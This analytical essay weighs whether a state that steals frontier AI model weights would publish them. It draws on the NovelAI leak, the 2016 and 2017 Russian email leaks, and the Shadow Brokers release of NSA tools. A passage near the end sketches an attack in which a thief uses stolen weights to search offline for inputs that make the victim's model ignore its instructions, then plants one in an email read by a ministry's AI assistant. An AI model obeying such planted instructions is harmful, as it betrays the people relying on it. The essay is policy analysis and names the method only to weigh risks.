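Many companies would ask their lawyers before using a stolen model. American law protects a trade secret only as long as it is not generally known to people who could profit from it. In 1999, a program called DeCSS that could decrypt DVDs appeared online. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the encryption, sued Andrew Bunner and others who had reposted the program. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a court could ban such reposting without violating free speech if the information was still a trade secret. A lower appeals court lifted the ban in 2004, finding that the program had probably spread so widely before the association sued that its contents were no longer secret. The court added that information posted online can remain secret, for example if the post is obscure or quickly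 disappears.

If courts treated weights the same way, a developer might keep its trade secret if it got the file taken down within an hour, but probably not if people had already downloaded it thousands of times. The thief would still be liable, although a foreign intelligence service has little to fear from a civil lawsuit. Methods that the weights don't reveal would remain protected.

The developer could also claim copyright. In November 2022, five weeks after the theft, NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, made such a claim when it asked Google to remove a link to an online notebook that distributed the leaked files. A Hugging Face user reproduced the request in a post titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* (roughly, "suspected copyright infringement"). Websites often comply with such requests to protect themselves, so a request can work even if the claim is weak. It is unclear whether a court would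 uphold the claim, because American copyright requires a human author and a program sets the weights during training.

Large companies would probably avoid the stolen model even if their lawyers thought they could win in court. A bank that ran it would risk a lawsuit from the developer and scrutiny from its regulator, and might lose access to the developer's other products. Since the bank can buy a model of similar quality or legally download a slightly weaker one, it has little reason to take these risks.

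People outside the reach of American courts would worry less about using the weights, as the rapid spread of NovelAI's model in China suggests. But many of them would not have been paying the developer anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so they would lose little revenue directly if a Chinese company used a stolen copy of one of their models. They would lose more if that company built a product that competed with theirs in other countries.

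A company could also hide where its model came from. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base for this model?*, someone who wanted to avoid stolen material asked the maker of an image model about its origins. The maker replied that he had merged several models, one of which might have contained NovelAI's, but had forgotten which ones. He promised to avoid leaked models in his next version. If an honest hobbyist can lose track, a company could deliberately hide the source more thoroughly, for instance by distilling the stolen model into a new one with entirely different weights. Its customers might then use the stolen abilities without knowing it, and the developer would struggle to prove anything in court.

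### Could the victim win anyway?

A thief such as Russia may be unable to undercut the developer's prices by itself. But once the weights are public, the developer may have to compete with every company with spare chips, some of which run data centres very efficiently.

These companies would also have no training costs to recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer charges $15 per million tokens for output that costs it $4 to produce. Another company has less efficient software and spends $6, but is willing to charge $7. The developer can keep its customers by matching this price, but it then earns $3 per million tokens instead of $11, losing almost three-quarters of the money it was going to spend on its next model.

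The legal risks would reduce this effect. The big American cloud companies would probably refuse to host the model, and a European hospital or law firm would hesitate to send its files to an unknown provider in a country where the developer can't sue. Many customers also pay for more than the model. They may have built their work around the developer's coding tools, or want a company they can call when something breaks. In rich countries the developer could probably keep its price well above $7, though perhaps not at $15.

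Releasing a better model would be the stronger reply. Banerjee expects a developer to do this if a thief sells access to its model, and Mistral more or less did so after the Miqu leak. Since a new model takes the lead every seven weeks or so, a frontier developer will often have one nearly ready. It could release that model early, but it would then have less time to test it for dangerous behaviour, and might have to release it before making sure that the thief couldn't steal it too.

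After the weights were published, the developer would have a better model to sell only if the thief had taken an older one. If the thief published the developer's newest unreleased model, the developer would have no better model until it had trained another, which could take many months. The developer could start selling that model the same day, with safeguards and customer support, but its competitors would be studying the same weights and training their own models on the stolen model's output.

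## What do the Russian dumps of 2016 and 2017 show?

States have already published other kinds of stolen material to hurt a rival. In a hack-and-leak operation, a state breaks into computers, steals private documents and releases them to affect events. The best-documented case is Russia's operation against Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016, because American investigators traced the hackers' messages, payments and servers. A similar leak hit Emmanuel Macron's campaign in France in 2017.

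### The 2016 operation

Much of the detail comes from the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), an indictment of 12 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Its charges are accusations that no court has tried. The U.S. Department of Justice published a fuller account in 2019, the report of special counsel Robert Mueller. Mueller's office also brought the indictment, so the two sources are not independent, but the Senate's intelligence committee reached the same conclusion in its own inquiry.

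On 19 March 2016, a GRU officer sent John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign, a fake Google security warning with a link for changing his password. Someone followed the link, and two days later the GRU copied more than 50,000 emails from his account. In April it used an employee's password to enter the network of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which helps Democrats win seats in the House of Representatives. From there it got into the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's governing body. Between about 25 May and 1 June it took thousands of emails from the DNC's mail server.

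The GRU was preparing to publish while it was still stealing. On 19 April, the day after it entered the DNC's network, it registered dcleaks.com, after first trying to register electionleaks.com. It paid with bitcoin it had mined. The GRU opened the site on 8 June and presented it as the work of "American hacktivists". DCLeaks was a front persona, an invented person or group through which a state releases material while denying its part. The GRU promoted the site through a Facebook account in the name of the fictitious Alice Donovan.

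The GRU created its second persona, Guccifer 2.0, in about a day. On 14 June the DNC and its security company announced that Russian government hackers had broken in. The next afternoon, someone using a GRU server in Moscow searched for English phrases such as "worldwide known" and "think twice about". About two hours after the last search, Guccifer 2.0 used several of those phrases in a blog post that blamed the break-in on a lone, supposedly Romanian hacker. Over the next four months the persona posted thousands of stolen documents, offered others to reporters, and gave a candidate for Congress material about an opponent.

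The GRU reached a much larger audience through WikiLeaks, a website known for publishing leaked government documents. On 22 June WikiLeaks asked Guccifer 2.0 for new material, promising "a much higher impact than what you are doing". Two weeks later it asked for anything about Clinton before the party's convention, to encourage conflict between her and Bernie Sanders, whom she had beaten to the nomination. On 14 July the GRU sent WikiLeaks instructions for opening an archive, and on 22 July, three days before the convention, WikiLeaks published more than 20,000 emails and other documents. It published the first of Podesta's emails on 7 October, the day a recording emerged of Donald Trump talking crudely about women. By the day before the election it had released 33 batches.

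Russia's GRU had by then held Podesta's emails for 200 days. Old emails can embarrass people as much as new ones, so the GRU lost little by waiting for a useful moment. A state that wanted to erase a developer's lead could not wait that long after the model's release.

### What Russia did not publish

Another group of Russian hackers was already in the DNC's network when the GRU arrived. CrowdStrike, the security company the DNC hired, calls this group Cozy Bear and dates its intrusion to the summer of 2015. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian government backed hackers target American political parties organizations and campaigns*, Cozy Bear monitored the DNC's email and chat messages and kept its access until at least June 2016. Western governments have since identified the group as part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Cozy Bear is not known to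 have published anything from the DNC.

Russia therefore both kept and published material from the same target. This may reflect the different work its agencies do. The SVR mainly collects intelligence, whereas the GRU also carries out sabotage and influence operations. The two groups do not seem to have worked together, so the Kremlin need not have decided which documents to release. If a Russian agency stole a frontier model, whether the model was published might depend partly on which agency had it.

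The GRU also left some of what it stole unpublished. In September 2016 it copied cloud-hosted DNC computers that held test versions of the party's analytics software, taking about 300 gigabytes according to Mueller. The Moscow Project's *The Stolen DNC Data That Wasn’t Released* (2019), a briefing from a group critical of Trump, notes that WikiLeaks released only emails and raises the question of what Russia did with the analytics and campaign plans. Nobody has answered this in public. Russia may have found a private use for the data or decided that it wouldn't interest voters.

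Some files that the GRU did release were more useful than embarrassing. In August, Guccifer 2.0 sent about 2.5 gigabytes of DCCC data to Aaron Nevins, a Florida lobbyist who ran a political blog. Nevins posted some of the party's analysis of local voters, which he later compared in the *Wall Street Journal* to a map of where an enemy's troops were. Guccifer 2.0 also asked Roger Stone, a longtime adviser to Trump, what he thought of the Democrats' turnout model, and Stone called it "pretty standard".

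These files are the closest thing in the 2016 operation to a stolen AI model, because a competitor could have used them to campaign better. Few people could use a turnout model, so the files attracted far less attention than the emails, where anyone could enjoy reading what Clinton's staff wrote about each other.

### How the United States responded

American officials at first took the DNC break-in for ordinary spying. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* found that hardly anyone in the administration had considered that Russia might use the stolen information as a weapon. Michael Daniel, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, thought the FBI should handle the break-in with the campaigns. Even after the personas began publishing in June, the administration changed its mind only when it received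 new intelligence.

President Obama warned Vladimir Putin in person in early September, and on 7 October the administration publicly blamed Russia. WikiLeaks began publishing Podesta's emails that same day. The administration had discussed punishing Russia before the election but held back, partly because it feared provoking something worse, such as tampering with the vote. Several officials thought the warnings had worked. The Senate committee was less sure, because Russia kept releasing emails and probing election systems until election day.

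On 29 December the United States penalised Russia by expelling 35 Russian officials, closing two Russian compounds and imposing sanctions on nine organisations and people, including the GRU and its chief. Even then, the State Department presented the expulsions as a response to Russia's harassment of American diplomats. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that the Treasury thought it had run out of economic measures that would hurt Russia without also hurting the United States or its allies. The National Security Agency (NSA) worried that retaliating with a cyberattack would reveal its own methods.

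Prosecutors then brought the July 2018 indictment. In October they charged seven GRU officers, some of them already named in July, over another set of leaks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US Charges Russian GRU Officers*, the GRU had spread private information about hundreds of athletes and anti-doping officials to distract from Russia's own doping programme. In April 2019 Attorney General William Barr said the hackers "remain at large", according to the Washington Examiner's *Mueller says Russia's GRU stole Clinton, DNC emails*.

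Publishing the emails therefore hurt Russia more than quietly reading them would have, but the damage was modest and came late. The sanctions did not stop the GRU, which was trying to break into the Macron campaign's email accounts about three months later. A government might punish the publication of a frontier model much more harshly, particularly if criminals then used the model to hurt its citizens. But it would face some of the same problems, including a shortage of unused sanctions.

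### The Macron leaks

On the evening of 5 May 2017, two days before the final round of the French presidential election, someone posted links to an archive of files from Macron's campaign. According to *The “Macron Leaks” Operation* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2019), the archive was 15 gigabytes and included 21,075 emails, none of them from Macron himself. The leak followed months of rumours, as well as forged papers that supposedly showed Macron had a secret offshore account. The hashtag #MacronLeaks appeared in almost half a million tweets within 24 hours, although many of these criticised the leak.

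Macron's staff had seen what happened to Clinton and expected an attack. They publicised attempts to hack them. Mounir Mahjoubi, who ran the campaign's digital operations, said that staff also tried to waste the hackers' time by typing false names and passwords into their fake login pages. They planted invented documents so that a thief could not be sure what was real. When the archive appeared, the campaign announced that it contained both genuine documents and forgeries, and nobody outside the campaign could quickly tell which was which.

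The announcement came a few minutes before midnight, when French law required candidates to stop campaigning until the polls closed on Sunday. The timing gave Macron's team the last word and kept his opponent, Marine Le Pen, from using the leak. The commission that oversees presidential campaigns asked the media not to report what was in the files, and most French news organisations held off. Macron won with 66.1% of the vote. Jeangène Vilmer credits the campaign's preparations and quick reaction, but also luck and features of French politics that existed before the attack.

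Planting fakes would help an AI developer less. A company could leave decoy weights on its servers, but the thief could find out they were useless by running them. People who download a model can test its abilities within hours, though not whether someone has altered it, while readers of a leaked email may never find out whether it is genuine.

Establishing and stating who carried out the French operation took much longer than in the American case. In June 2017 Guillaume Poupard, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, said that his investigators had found no trace of the GRU's hackers and that the attack was so simple that almost anyone could have done it. Jeangène Vilmer concluded two years later that the operation was probably the work of both Russian intelligence and the American far right. In October 2020, an American grand jury charged GRU officers with trying to break into the campaign's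 accounts but did not identify the people who posted the files.

The French government did not formally accuse Russia until 29 April 2025, almost eight years after the leak. In a statement condemning several cyberattacks by the GRU's hackers, the foreign ministry listed the attempt to destabilise the 2017 election among their earlier operations. By then France was already imposing heavy sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, so the accusation probably made little practical difference. A front persona can thus be useful even if it eventually fails, as long as it creates enough doubt to delay a response until the victim has less reason to make one.

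### What the leaks achieved

The 2016 leaks affected news coverage. Two days after WikiLeaks published the first emails, some of which showed DNC staff disparaging Sanders, Debbie Wasserman Schultz announced that she would resign as the DNC's chair. Reporters then found new stories in Podesta's emails throughout the last month of the campaign.

The effect of the 2016 leaks on the US election is disputed. Trump won by fewer than 80,000 votes across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, so even a small effect could have been decisive. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argued in her book *Cyberwar* (2018) that Russia probably helped elect him, partly because the leaks changed what journalists covered and what they asked in the debates. But the leaks' effect is hard to separate from that of other events that autumn. Eleven days before the vote, the FBI announced that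 it was reviewing more emails in its investigation of Clinton's private server, and many voters may have confused these with the hacked emails. America's intelligence agencies did not estimate Russia's effect on the outcome.

The French case is a little clearer. Macron did slightly better in the election than in the final polls, which suggests that the leak did him no serious harm.

Russia may not have needed to change the result to consider the American operation a success, because only one of its aims, helping Trump, required anyone to vote for him. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate report details ‘counterintelligence threat’ posed by Russian influence campaign*, the Senate committee's final volume concluded that Putin ordered the operation and that Moscow also wanted to hurt Clinton's campaign, tarnish the presidency she was expected to win and undermine American democracy.

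American politicians still argue about Putin's motives. In July 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, declassified a House report that questioned whether Putin had preferred Trump. Senator Warner's office (2025) called the report partisan and repeated the Senate committee's unanimous finding that Russia had run a large influence campaign. This argument is mostly about whom Putin wanted to win, and it does little to weaken the evidence about the theft and the personas.

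### When the hack becomes the story

James Shires explains in *The Simulation of Scandal* why some leaks hurt their targets more than others. A scandal requires a secret that people feel shows someone breaking moral rules he claims to follow. The DNC emails caused a scandal because Clinton presented herself as competent and trustworthy, and her opponents could use the emails to portray her as crooked. Shires calls hack-and-leak operations the "simulation of scandal" because the leaker deliberately directs this moral judgment at a chosen target. Even when the emails are genuine, the leaker chooses which ones people see and when.

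The leaker risks becoming the target of the scandal. Shires argues that if people learn the information came from a hack, they may start judging the hacker instead of the person exposed. He studied four leaks between 2016 and 2019 that targeted people with influence in American politics. The victims or others blamed governments in the Persian Gulf, all of which denied involvement. When a tabloid published private messages and photos belonging to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, Bezos responded with lawyers and a technical investigation, and much of the coverage turned to whether Saudi Arabia had hacked his phone.

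Iran had a similar experience in 2024. That summer, its hackers took over Stone's email account and used it to send a deceptive email to Trump's campaign. From 22 July, someone calling himself Robert offered files from the campaign to *Politico*, and later to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The files included a 271-page report on the possible weaknesses of JD Vance, Trump's running mate. All three outlets declined to publish the documents and instead reported on the hack, after Trump's campaign blamed Iran on 10 August. American agencies confirmed Iran's role on 19 August.

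The hackers had also sent excerpts to people connected with Joe Biden's campaign, and investigators found no sign that anyone had replied. On 26 September the independent journalist Ken Klippenstein finally published the Vance report, which consisted largely of Vance's public statements. The social network X suspended Klippenstein's account. The next day prosecutors charged three members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Trump and Vance later won the election.

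In mid-2025 Robert reappeared and told Reuters that the group had another 100 gigabytes of emails from Trump's associates and was thinking of selling them. A state can evidently keep stolen documents for a year and still hope to sell or publish them.

Iran failed largely because editors declined to publish what its hackers had stolen, as they had in France. Editors would be much less of an obstacle to publishing a model, because anyone who wanted it could download it from a working link. News coverage of the theft would help people find it, even if every article condemned the thief.

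Weights also don't contain a secret about anyone's behaviour, so if a state published only the weights, news coverage would be about the hack from the first day. This might suit a state that wanted to humiliate the developer, but people would also want to know who had taken the file. The state could try to divert attention by releasing internal emails about the company's safety problems alongside the weights, perhaps under the name of an invented employee with a guilty conscience.

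### Documents and capabilities

Podesta's emails could embarrass Clinton only if other people read them. The GRU could read them all before releasing them and still knew what was in them afterwards, though it gave up some private uses, such as blackmail. A model is different because its value comes from using it, so a state that publishes one gives up exclusive use of it.

The table sets the two kinds of material against the terms of the earlier inequality. The entries for weights are inferences.

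| What the state weighs | Stolen emails | Stolen frontier weights |
|---|---|---|
| L, victim's lost lead over third parties | Hardly applies | Large if the model is new |
| D, disorder and embarrassment | The main aim, with uncertain results | Embarrassment from the theft, and harm by dangerous users |
| E, exclusivity lost | Small | Large for a state that can run the model at scale |
| H, harm from stronger third parties | Almost none | Possibly serious |
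| C, exposure | A cost that Russia accepted | Probably higher |

Russia could publish emails even if it expected only a modest gain, because it had little to lose. Podesta's correspondence, for example, did not help anyone attack Russian banks. The leaks are fairly good evidence that Russia will publish stolen material through personas that investigators may expose, and that it will put up with sanctions and indictments for doing so. Iran's attempt suggests that Russia is not alone in this willingness. But neither country had to give up a valuable capability or hand one to its enemies, so these cases are weak evidence of how they would weigh those losses.

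Being caught may also have given Russia less to lose by publishing. Guccifer 2.0 appeared the day after the DNC blamed Russia, by which time CrowdStrike was already removing the hackers from the network. The GRU had been planning to publish something since April, but after the accusation, releasing DNC documents would no longer reveal a secret break-in. If a developer publicly accused a state of stealing its weights, the state would likewise have less reason to keep quiet about the theft, but it would have as much reason as before to keep the model to itself.

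Shires notes in passing that leaks can also release capabilities as computer code. Stolen software resembles model weights more closely than emails do, because people can run it. In August 2016, between the DNC and Podesta releases, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools.

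## What happened when stolen NSA hacking tools were published?

The publication of the NSA's stolen hacking tools is the closest precedent for publishing stolen model weights. The most important tools were exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to break into a computer. The NSA had kept them secret so it could spy on other countries. Within three months of the last big release, North Korea and Russia had each used some of them in an attack that spread around the world. But nobody has publicly established that a state released the tools, so this may not be an example of a state publishing what it stole.

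### The releases

On 13 August 2016 the Shadow Brokers announced on Twitter that they had hacked the "Equation Group", the name that the Russian security company Kaspersky had given the NSA's hackers. They posted a free sample of exploits for network equipment made by Cisco, Juniper and other companies, along with an encrypted archive that they offered to the highest bidder. They talked of raising a million bitcoins, worth more than $500 million at the time, but the auction raised almost nothing. The security researcher Nicholas Weaver, cited in Fortune (2016), called the archive a "blackmail file" because the group could open it to everyone at any time by publishing the password.

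Over the following months the group wrote long, taunting posts in broken English. In October it published a list of servers that the NSA had supposedly broken into, and in January 2017 it offered the agency's Windows exploits for sale. On 14 March Microsoft released a patch for the flaws that several of these exploits used. On 8 April the Shadow Brokers published the password to the old archive, in a post that attacked President Trump partly over a missile strike on a Syrian airfield. On 14 April they released the Windows tools for free. These included EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers, and DoublePulsar, a backdoor that let an intruder run programs on a computer he had broken into.

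The NSA probably prompted Microsoft's patch. In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that the agency had warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw in advance. It had been slower to warn the makers of the network equipment. According to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016), it watched for signs that foreign spies or criminals were using the missing tools, saw none against American or allied targets, and so did not feel obliged to alert the manufacturers immediately. It seems to have disclosed the Windows flaws only when it expected the Shadow Brokers to publish them.

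### Who released the tools?

Dagens PS's *Shadow Brokers*, a Swedish article from May 2026, reports that nobody has identified the group that published the tools and that police have arrested no one for the leak. No government appears to have formally accused anyone of publishing the tools, although the United States has charged people with using them.

Many people suspected Russia from the start. The first sample appeared three weeks after WikiLeaks published the DNC's emails, and Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked the agency's documents in 2013, guessed that the two were connected. Fortune (2016) reported his tweet that the release was probably "more diplomacy than intelligence", meaning a warning to Washington not to retaliate too strongly. According to The Hacker News, Russian hackers had also stolen NSA tools before, from the home computer of Nghia Pho, an NSA developer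 who had been taking secret files home since 2010. Nobody has shown that the Shadow Brokers' files were among those stolen from Pho.

Other evidence points to someone inside the NSA. A *New York Times* investigation from November 2017, reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, found that the group had obtained whole tool kits intact, as if an employee had walked out with a memory stick, along with internal presentations that no hacker would have left on a server during an operation. When Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, wrote about the group, it replied with details of his secret operations. American officials strongly believed that Russia was responsible, but after 15 months they still didn't know whether it had hacked the agency, received the files from an insider, or both. ITPro's *Was an insider behind the NSA hack?*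 describes a linguistic analysis suggesting that an English speaker at the agency wrote the group's broken English.

Schneier tried to identify the publisher by elimination. A whistleblower would have released documents showing wrongdoing, and would not have waited three years to release code. Criminals would have used the exploits to make money. That left a state able to hack the NSA and willing to anger it. He thought Israel and France were able but unwilling, and North Korea and Iran were probably unable. China was trying to improve its relations with the United States, so only Russia remained. But Schneier doubted this answer, because Russia would have gained much more by keeping the tools secret. He finally considered a lone hacker who might have found the files in the collection of Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had hoarded them at home. Martin could not have been the publisher,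 because the Shadow Brokers kept posting while he was in custody.

Russia is the most plausible state behind the NSA leak, but an individual may well have done it. Russia was also the prime suspect when WikiLeaks began publishing a large set of CIA hacking tools and documents in March 2017, according to the same *New York Times* investigation. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of giving them to WikiLeaks. The NSA leak therefore doesn't prove that a state will publish a stolen capability.

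The NSA leak shows that a publisher can stay anonymous for a decade despite a huge investigation. If a state was responsible, it has faced almost no consequences so far.

### Buckeye kept its copy secret

Another group was privately using some of the same technology before the Shadow Brokers published it. *Buckeye*, a report by the American security company Symantec, traces the first known use to 31 March 2016, when a group that Symantec calls Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. The group broke in with its own tool, Bemstour, and installed a variant of the NSA's DoublePulsar, which the Shadow Brokers released more than a year later.

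Symantec does not say which country Buckeye works for, but the American government and other security companies link it to China, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked*. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three of its alleged members.

Buckeye may never have broken into the NSA. Symantec's preferred explanation is that the group recorded the network traffic from an NSA attack and built its own version of the tools from the recording. Symantec found less support for the other possibilities, a poorly protected NSA server or a disloyal employee. *UPSynergy* (Lechtik and Grossman, 2019), an analysis for the security company Check Point, found more evidence for the recording theory. Some numbers that should differ with every connection were fixed in Bemstour's code, as though a programmer had copied them from recorded traffic. Buckeye had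 also found a new Windows flaw so that it could attack more recent versions. It would hardly have needed the flaw if it had had the NSA's own kit, which could already attack some of those versions.

The DoublePulsar code seems to have been a direct copy, which Buckeye wrapped in two layers of encryption. Lechtik and Grossman think the group wanted to hide that it was using what looked like an American backdoor. CERT-EU, the European Union's cybersecurity team, cautioned in *Gothic Panda possibly used DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers leak* (2019) that no other source had yet backed up Symantec's report. Check Point's analysis came out four months later.

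If the recording theory is right, what Buckeye did was closer to distillation than to stealing weights, since it rebuilt a rival's capability from its output. Buckeye then used the rebuilt tools to spy on a few organisations, and the public did not hear of it for three years. Microsoft's March 2017 patch closed one of the two flaws that Bemstour needed, so Buckeye also lost part of its advantage in the Shadow Brokers affair.

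Buckeye is only one case, but there are probably others that nobody has caught. Public examples will therefore make publication look more common, relative to secret use, than it is.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Within two weeks of the April release, researchers scanning the internet had found DoublePulsar on more than 200,000 computers. On 12 May, a program called WannaCry began locking people's files and demanding $300 in bitcoin to unlock them. It used EternalBlue to copy itself to any unpatched Windows computer it could reach, so nobody had to click on a link. Hospitals in England cancelled operations and diverted ambulances.

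About seven hours after the attack began, a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of it by accident. The program tried to contact an unused web address before it locked any files, and shut itself down if it got a reply. Hutchins registered the address, which also let his employer, Kryptos Logic, count the computers that contacted it.

Europol, the EU's police agency, said WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 150 countries, while Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* gives more than 300,000. Kryptos Logic later counted about 727,000 affected internet addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *China, U.S. Most Affected by WannaCry Ransomware*, but several computers can share an address and one computer can use several. Damage estimates range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The security vendor Adaptive Security traces the $4 billion figure to a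 model by the risk company Cyence, and puts the cost to England's health service at £92 million. The attackers collected only about $143,000 in ransom. In December 2017 the United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Officers of the GRU, the agency behind the 2016 election leaks, hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used. It looked like ransomware, but its purpose was to destroy data. It spread from Ukraine through the networks of international companies. The shipping company Maersk lost the data on 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, according to Dagens PS. FedEx put its loss at $300 million. The most common estimate of the total damage is $10 billion. Tom Bossert, Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* that this was the White House's figure.

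The leaked exploits account for only part of NotPetya's spread. The malware also collected passwords from each computer it infected and tried them on others, so it could enter machines that had Microsoft's patch. The GRU could have attacked Ukraine without the NSA's tools, though the attack would probably have spread less widely.

Publication also helped both attackers hide. Once EternalBlue was public, using it no longer suggested that a state had stolen it from the NSA. A state secretly running a stolen AI model might see a similar benefit in publishing the weights, because anyone who later found it using the model could not be sure it was the thief.

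### What the NSA lost

Former officials described the damage to American intelligence as severe. Leon Panetta, who had run the CIA and the Pentagon, told the *New York Times* that after a leak of this kind "you essentially have to start over." Former employees said the NSA had shut down some projects after a decade of work because the Shadow Brokers had published the software those projects relied on. The NSA was also starting fewer new operations while it rebuilt its tools.

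These accounts come partly from anonymous sources, and outsiders can't measure lost intelligence. The NSA refused to discuss the leak, though it denied that morale had suffered. Still, the claim that the agency had to replace many of its tools is easy to believe, because antivirus companies could study the published code and update their products to detect it. A foreign ministry that had never noticed the NSA in its network might then have received an alert.

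### How much did Russia suffer?

Russia was an early victim of WannaCry. In the first hours, Kaspersky recorded more than 45,000 attacks in 74 countries, most of them in Russia, according to its research site, Securelist. CIO Dive names the phone company Megafon and the Interior Ministry among the victims. The ministry said about 1,000 of its computers were affected.

Early reports exaggerated Russia's share of infected machines. Some put it at between half and three-quarters, according to the Russian antivirus company Doctor Web. Kaspersky has an unusually large number of Russian customers, and by 15 May it had warned that its figures reflected this and that requests to the address Hutchins had registered would give a more accurate picture. The table shows the requests that computers in five places sent to that address over about two weeks. The last column divides them by each place's 2017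 population.

| Place | Requests | Requests per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| China | 6.26 million | 4.5 |
| United States | 1.17 million | 3.6 |
| Russia | 1 million | 7 |
| India | 540,000 | 0.4 |
| Taiwan | 375,000 | 16 |

China had by far the most requests, and the United States had slightly more than Russia. For its size, though, Russia had about twice as many as the United States. The comparison is rough because one computer could send many requests, and the count misses the hours before Hutchins registered the address, when Kaspersky saw the most attacks in Russia.

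Some of the damage in Russia and China resulted from local conditions that whoever released the exploits did not control. Segal (2017), of the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that many computers in both countries ran pirated copies of Windows, which did not prompt users to install the patch. Chinese universities were also hit hard. Most Chinese internet providers had blocked the connection that EternalBlue used, but many universities and other public institutions had not, according to Global Voices' *Why is China Home to Half of the Computers Infected With WannaCry* (2017).

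NotPetya also hit the state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz in Russia. This was clearly blowback from Russia's own attack on Ukraine. WannaCry's damage in Russia counts as blowback on the publisher only if Russia released the tools.

Even then, the Kremlin may not have considered the damage to Russia serious. Vladimir Putin said that Russian institutions had suffered no significant damage from WannaCry, and he used the attack to criticise Washington. In remarks reproduced by Liberty Nation, he called American intelligence the original source of the virus and warned that such "genies" could harm their creators. A developer whose stolen model helped criminals would probably face the same accusation, whoever had published it.

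### Destroying a capability and diluting one

An exploit works only until the flaw it uses is fixed. Publishing the NSA's exploits destroyed much of the agency's capability, because software companies could then fix the flaws and the agency's targets could check their computers for its backdoors. This would have made a rival safer from American spying even if no third party had ever used the tools, which weakens Schneier's objection to the Russian theory. Russia could have used the tools privately to detect NSA hackers on its own networks, but by publishing them it could get antivirus companies around the world to help.

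No patch can disable a published model as it can a published exploit, so the developer could still use the model and would lose only its lead over third parties. A state therefore has less to gain from publishing a rival's weights than the NSA's rivals had from the publication of the agency's exploits, and the Shadow Brokers' example makes publishing weights look more attractive than it is.

A state that publishes an exploit also loses much of its own use of it, because the patch closes the flaw to everyone, while a state that publishes weights loses only its exclusivity and can go on using the model. But a new frontier model would be worth more to a state with enough chips to run it than the NSA files were to their holder. None of the files dated from after 2013, so their holder may have already got what it wanted from them, and Microsoft could have found the flaws by itself at any time.

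An exploit can take a long time to lose its value. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) found that many organisations still had not patched their systems or removed the infection at the end of 2017. A version of WannaCry stopped production at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC in August 2018, and Symantec saw Bemstour in use a month later. Criminals and less careful spies could therefore keep using the published flaws for more than a year. But each organisation could protect itself by installing a free update, while people threatened by the misuse of a published model have no equivalent protection.

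This difference also affects threats to publish. The Shadow Brokers showed how a thief can prove what it has without revealing who it is, by releasing a genuine sample under an invented name and keeping the rest encrypted. Someone who had stolen weights could do the same with a single layer of the model. The developer could check the layer against its own copy, but nobody else could use it by itself. The NSA weakened the threat by warning Microsoft, which released a patch a month before the exploits were published. A developer could not issue a patch that made its stolen weights less useful, so the threat would last until third parties had an equally good model from elsewhere.

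## What would a state give up or risk by publishing?

A state that publishes stolen weights keeps its own copy, but third parties can use the model too, and the victim learns of the theft. The state may also face punishment if others find out it was responsible. How much it loses depends partly on how it was using the model in private.

### What the model is worth in private

A spy agency that steals a frontier model's weights can run the model on its own computers, where the developer can't watch, and it keeps this advantage even after it publishes the weights. If the agency instead used the model through an account opened under a false name, the developer might notice. In 2025 Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations (Sarah A, 2026, *The AI in APT*). Anthropic has also banned accounts that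 used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

Publishing the weights would make the model less valuable for some other uses. The Cipher Brief suggests that stolen models could help Chinese hackers find software flaws that nobody else knows about. Each flaw is useful to them only until someone fixes it, and if everyone had the model, software makers could find the same flaws. Even without publication, the developer still has the original, which it and its government can use to check their own software. They would probably do so more urgently if they knew about the theft.

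The state could also use the stolen model to speed up its own AI research. Suppose the model doubles the speed of research. A state that uses it for eight months does 16 months of work and gains eight months on any third party that lacks it. If the state publishes the weights after two months, competitors with enough chips speed up as well, and its gain stops at two months. Publication doesn't change its position relative to the victim, whose researchers already had the model.

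A less obvious use is to study a model that the victim's government and companies rely on. With the weights, the thief can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the model's output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model ignore its instructions. It can test millions of inputs without the developer seeing any of them. The thief could then hide a successful input in an email that a ministry's AI assistant will read. Sarah A describes how British codebreakers in the Second World War read messages encrypted on the Enigma machine while German commanders went on trusting it. The thief would likewise depend on the victim continuing to trust its model. Publishing the weights would reveal the theft, and the developer could then retrain or replace the model.

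The table shows which uses depend on keeping the theft secret from the victim and which depend on exclusivity.

| Private use | Must the victim be unaware? | Must third parties lack the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model unobserved | No | No |
| Finding software flaws to exploit | It helps | Yes |
| Faster AI research | No | Yes, to stay ahead of them |
| Finding inputs that fool the victim's model | Yes | Yes, since others could find and report them |
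| Trading copies or access with allies | No | Yes |
| Stealing the next model by the same route | Yes | No |

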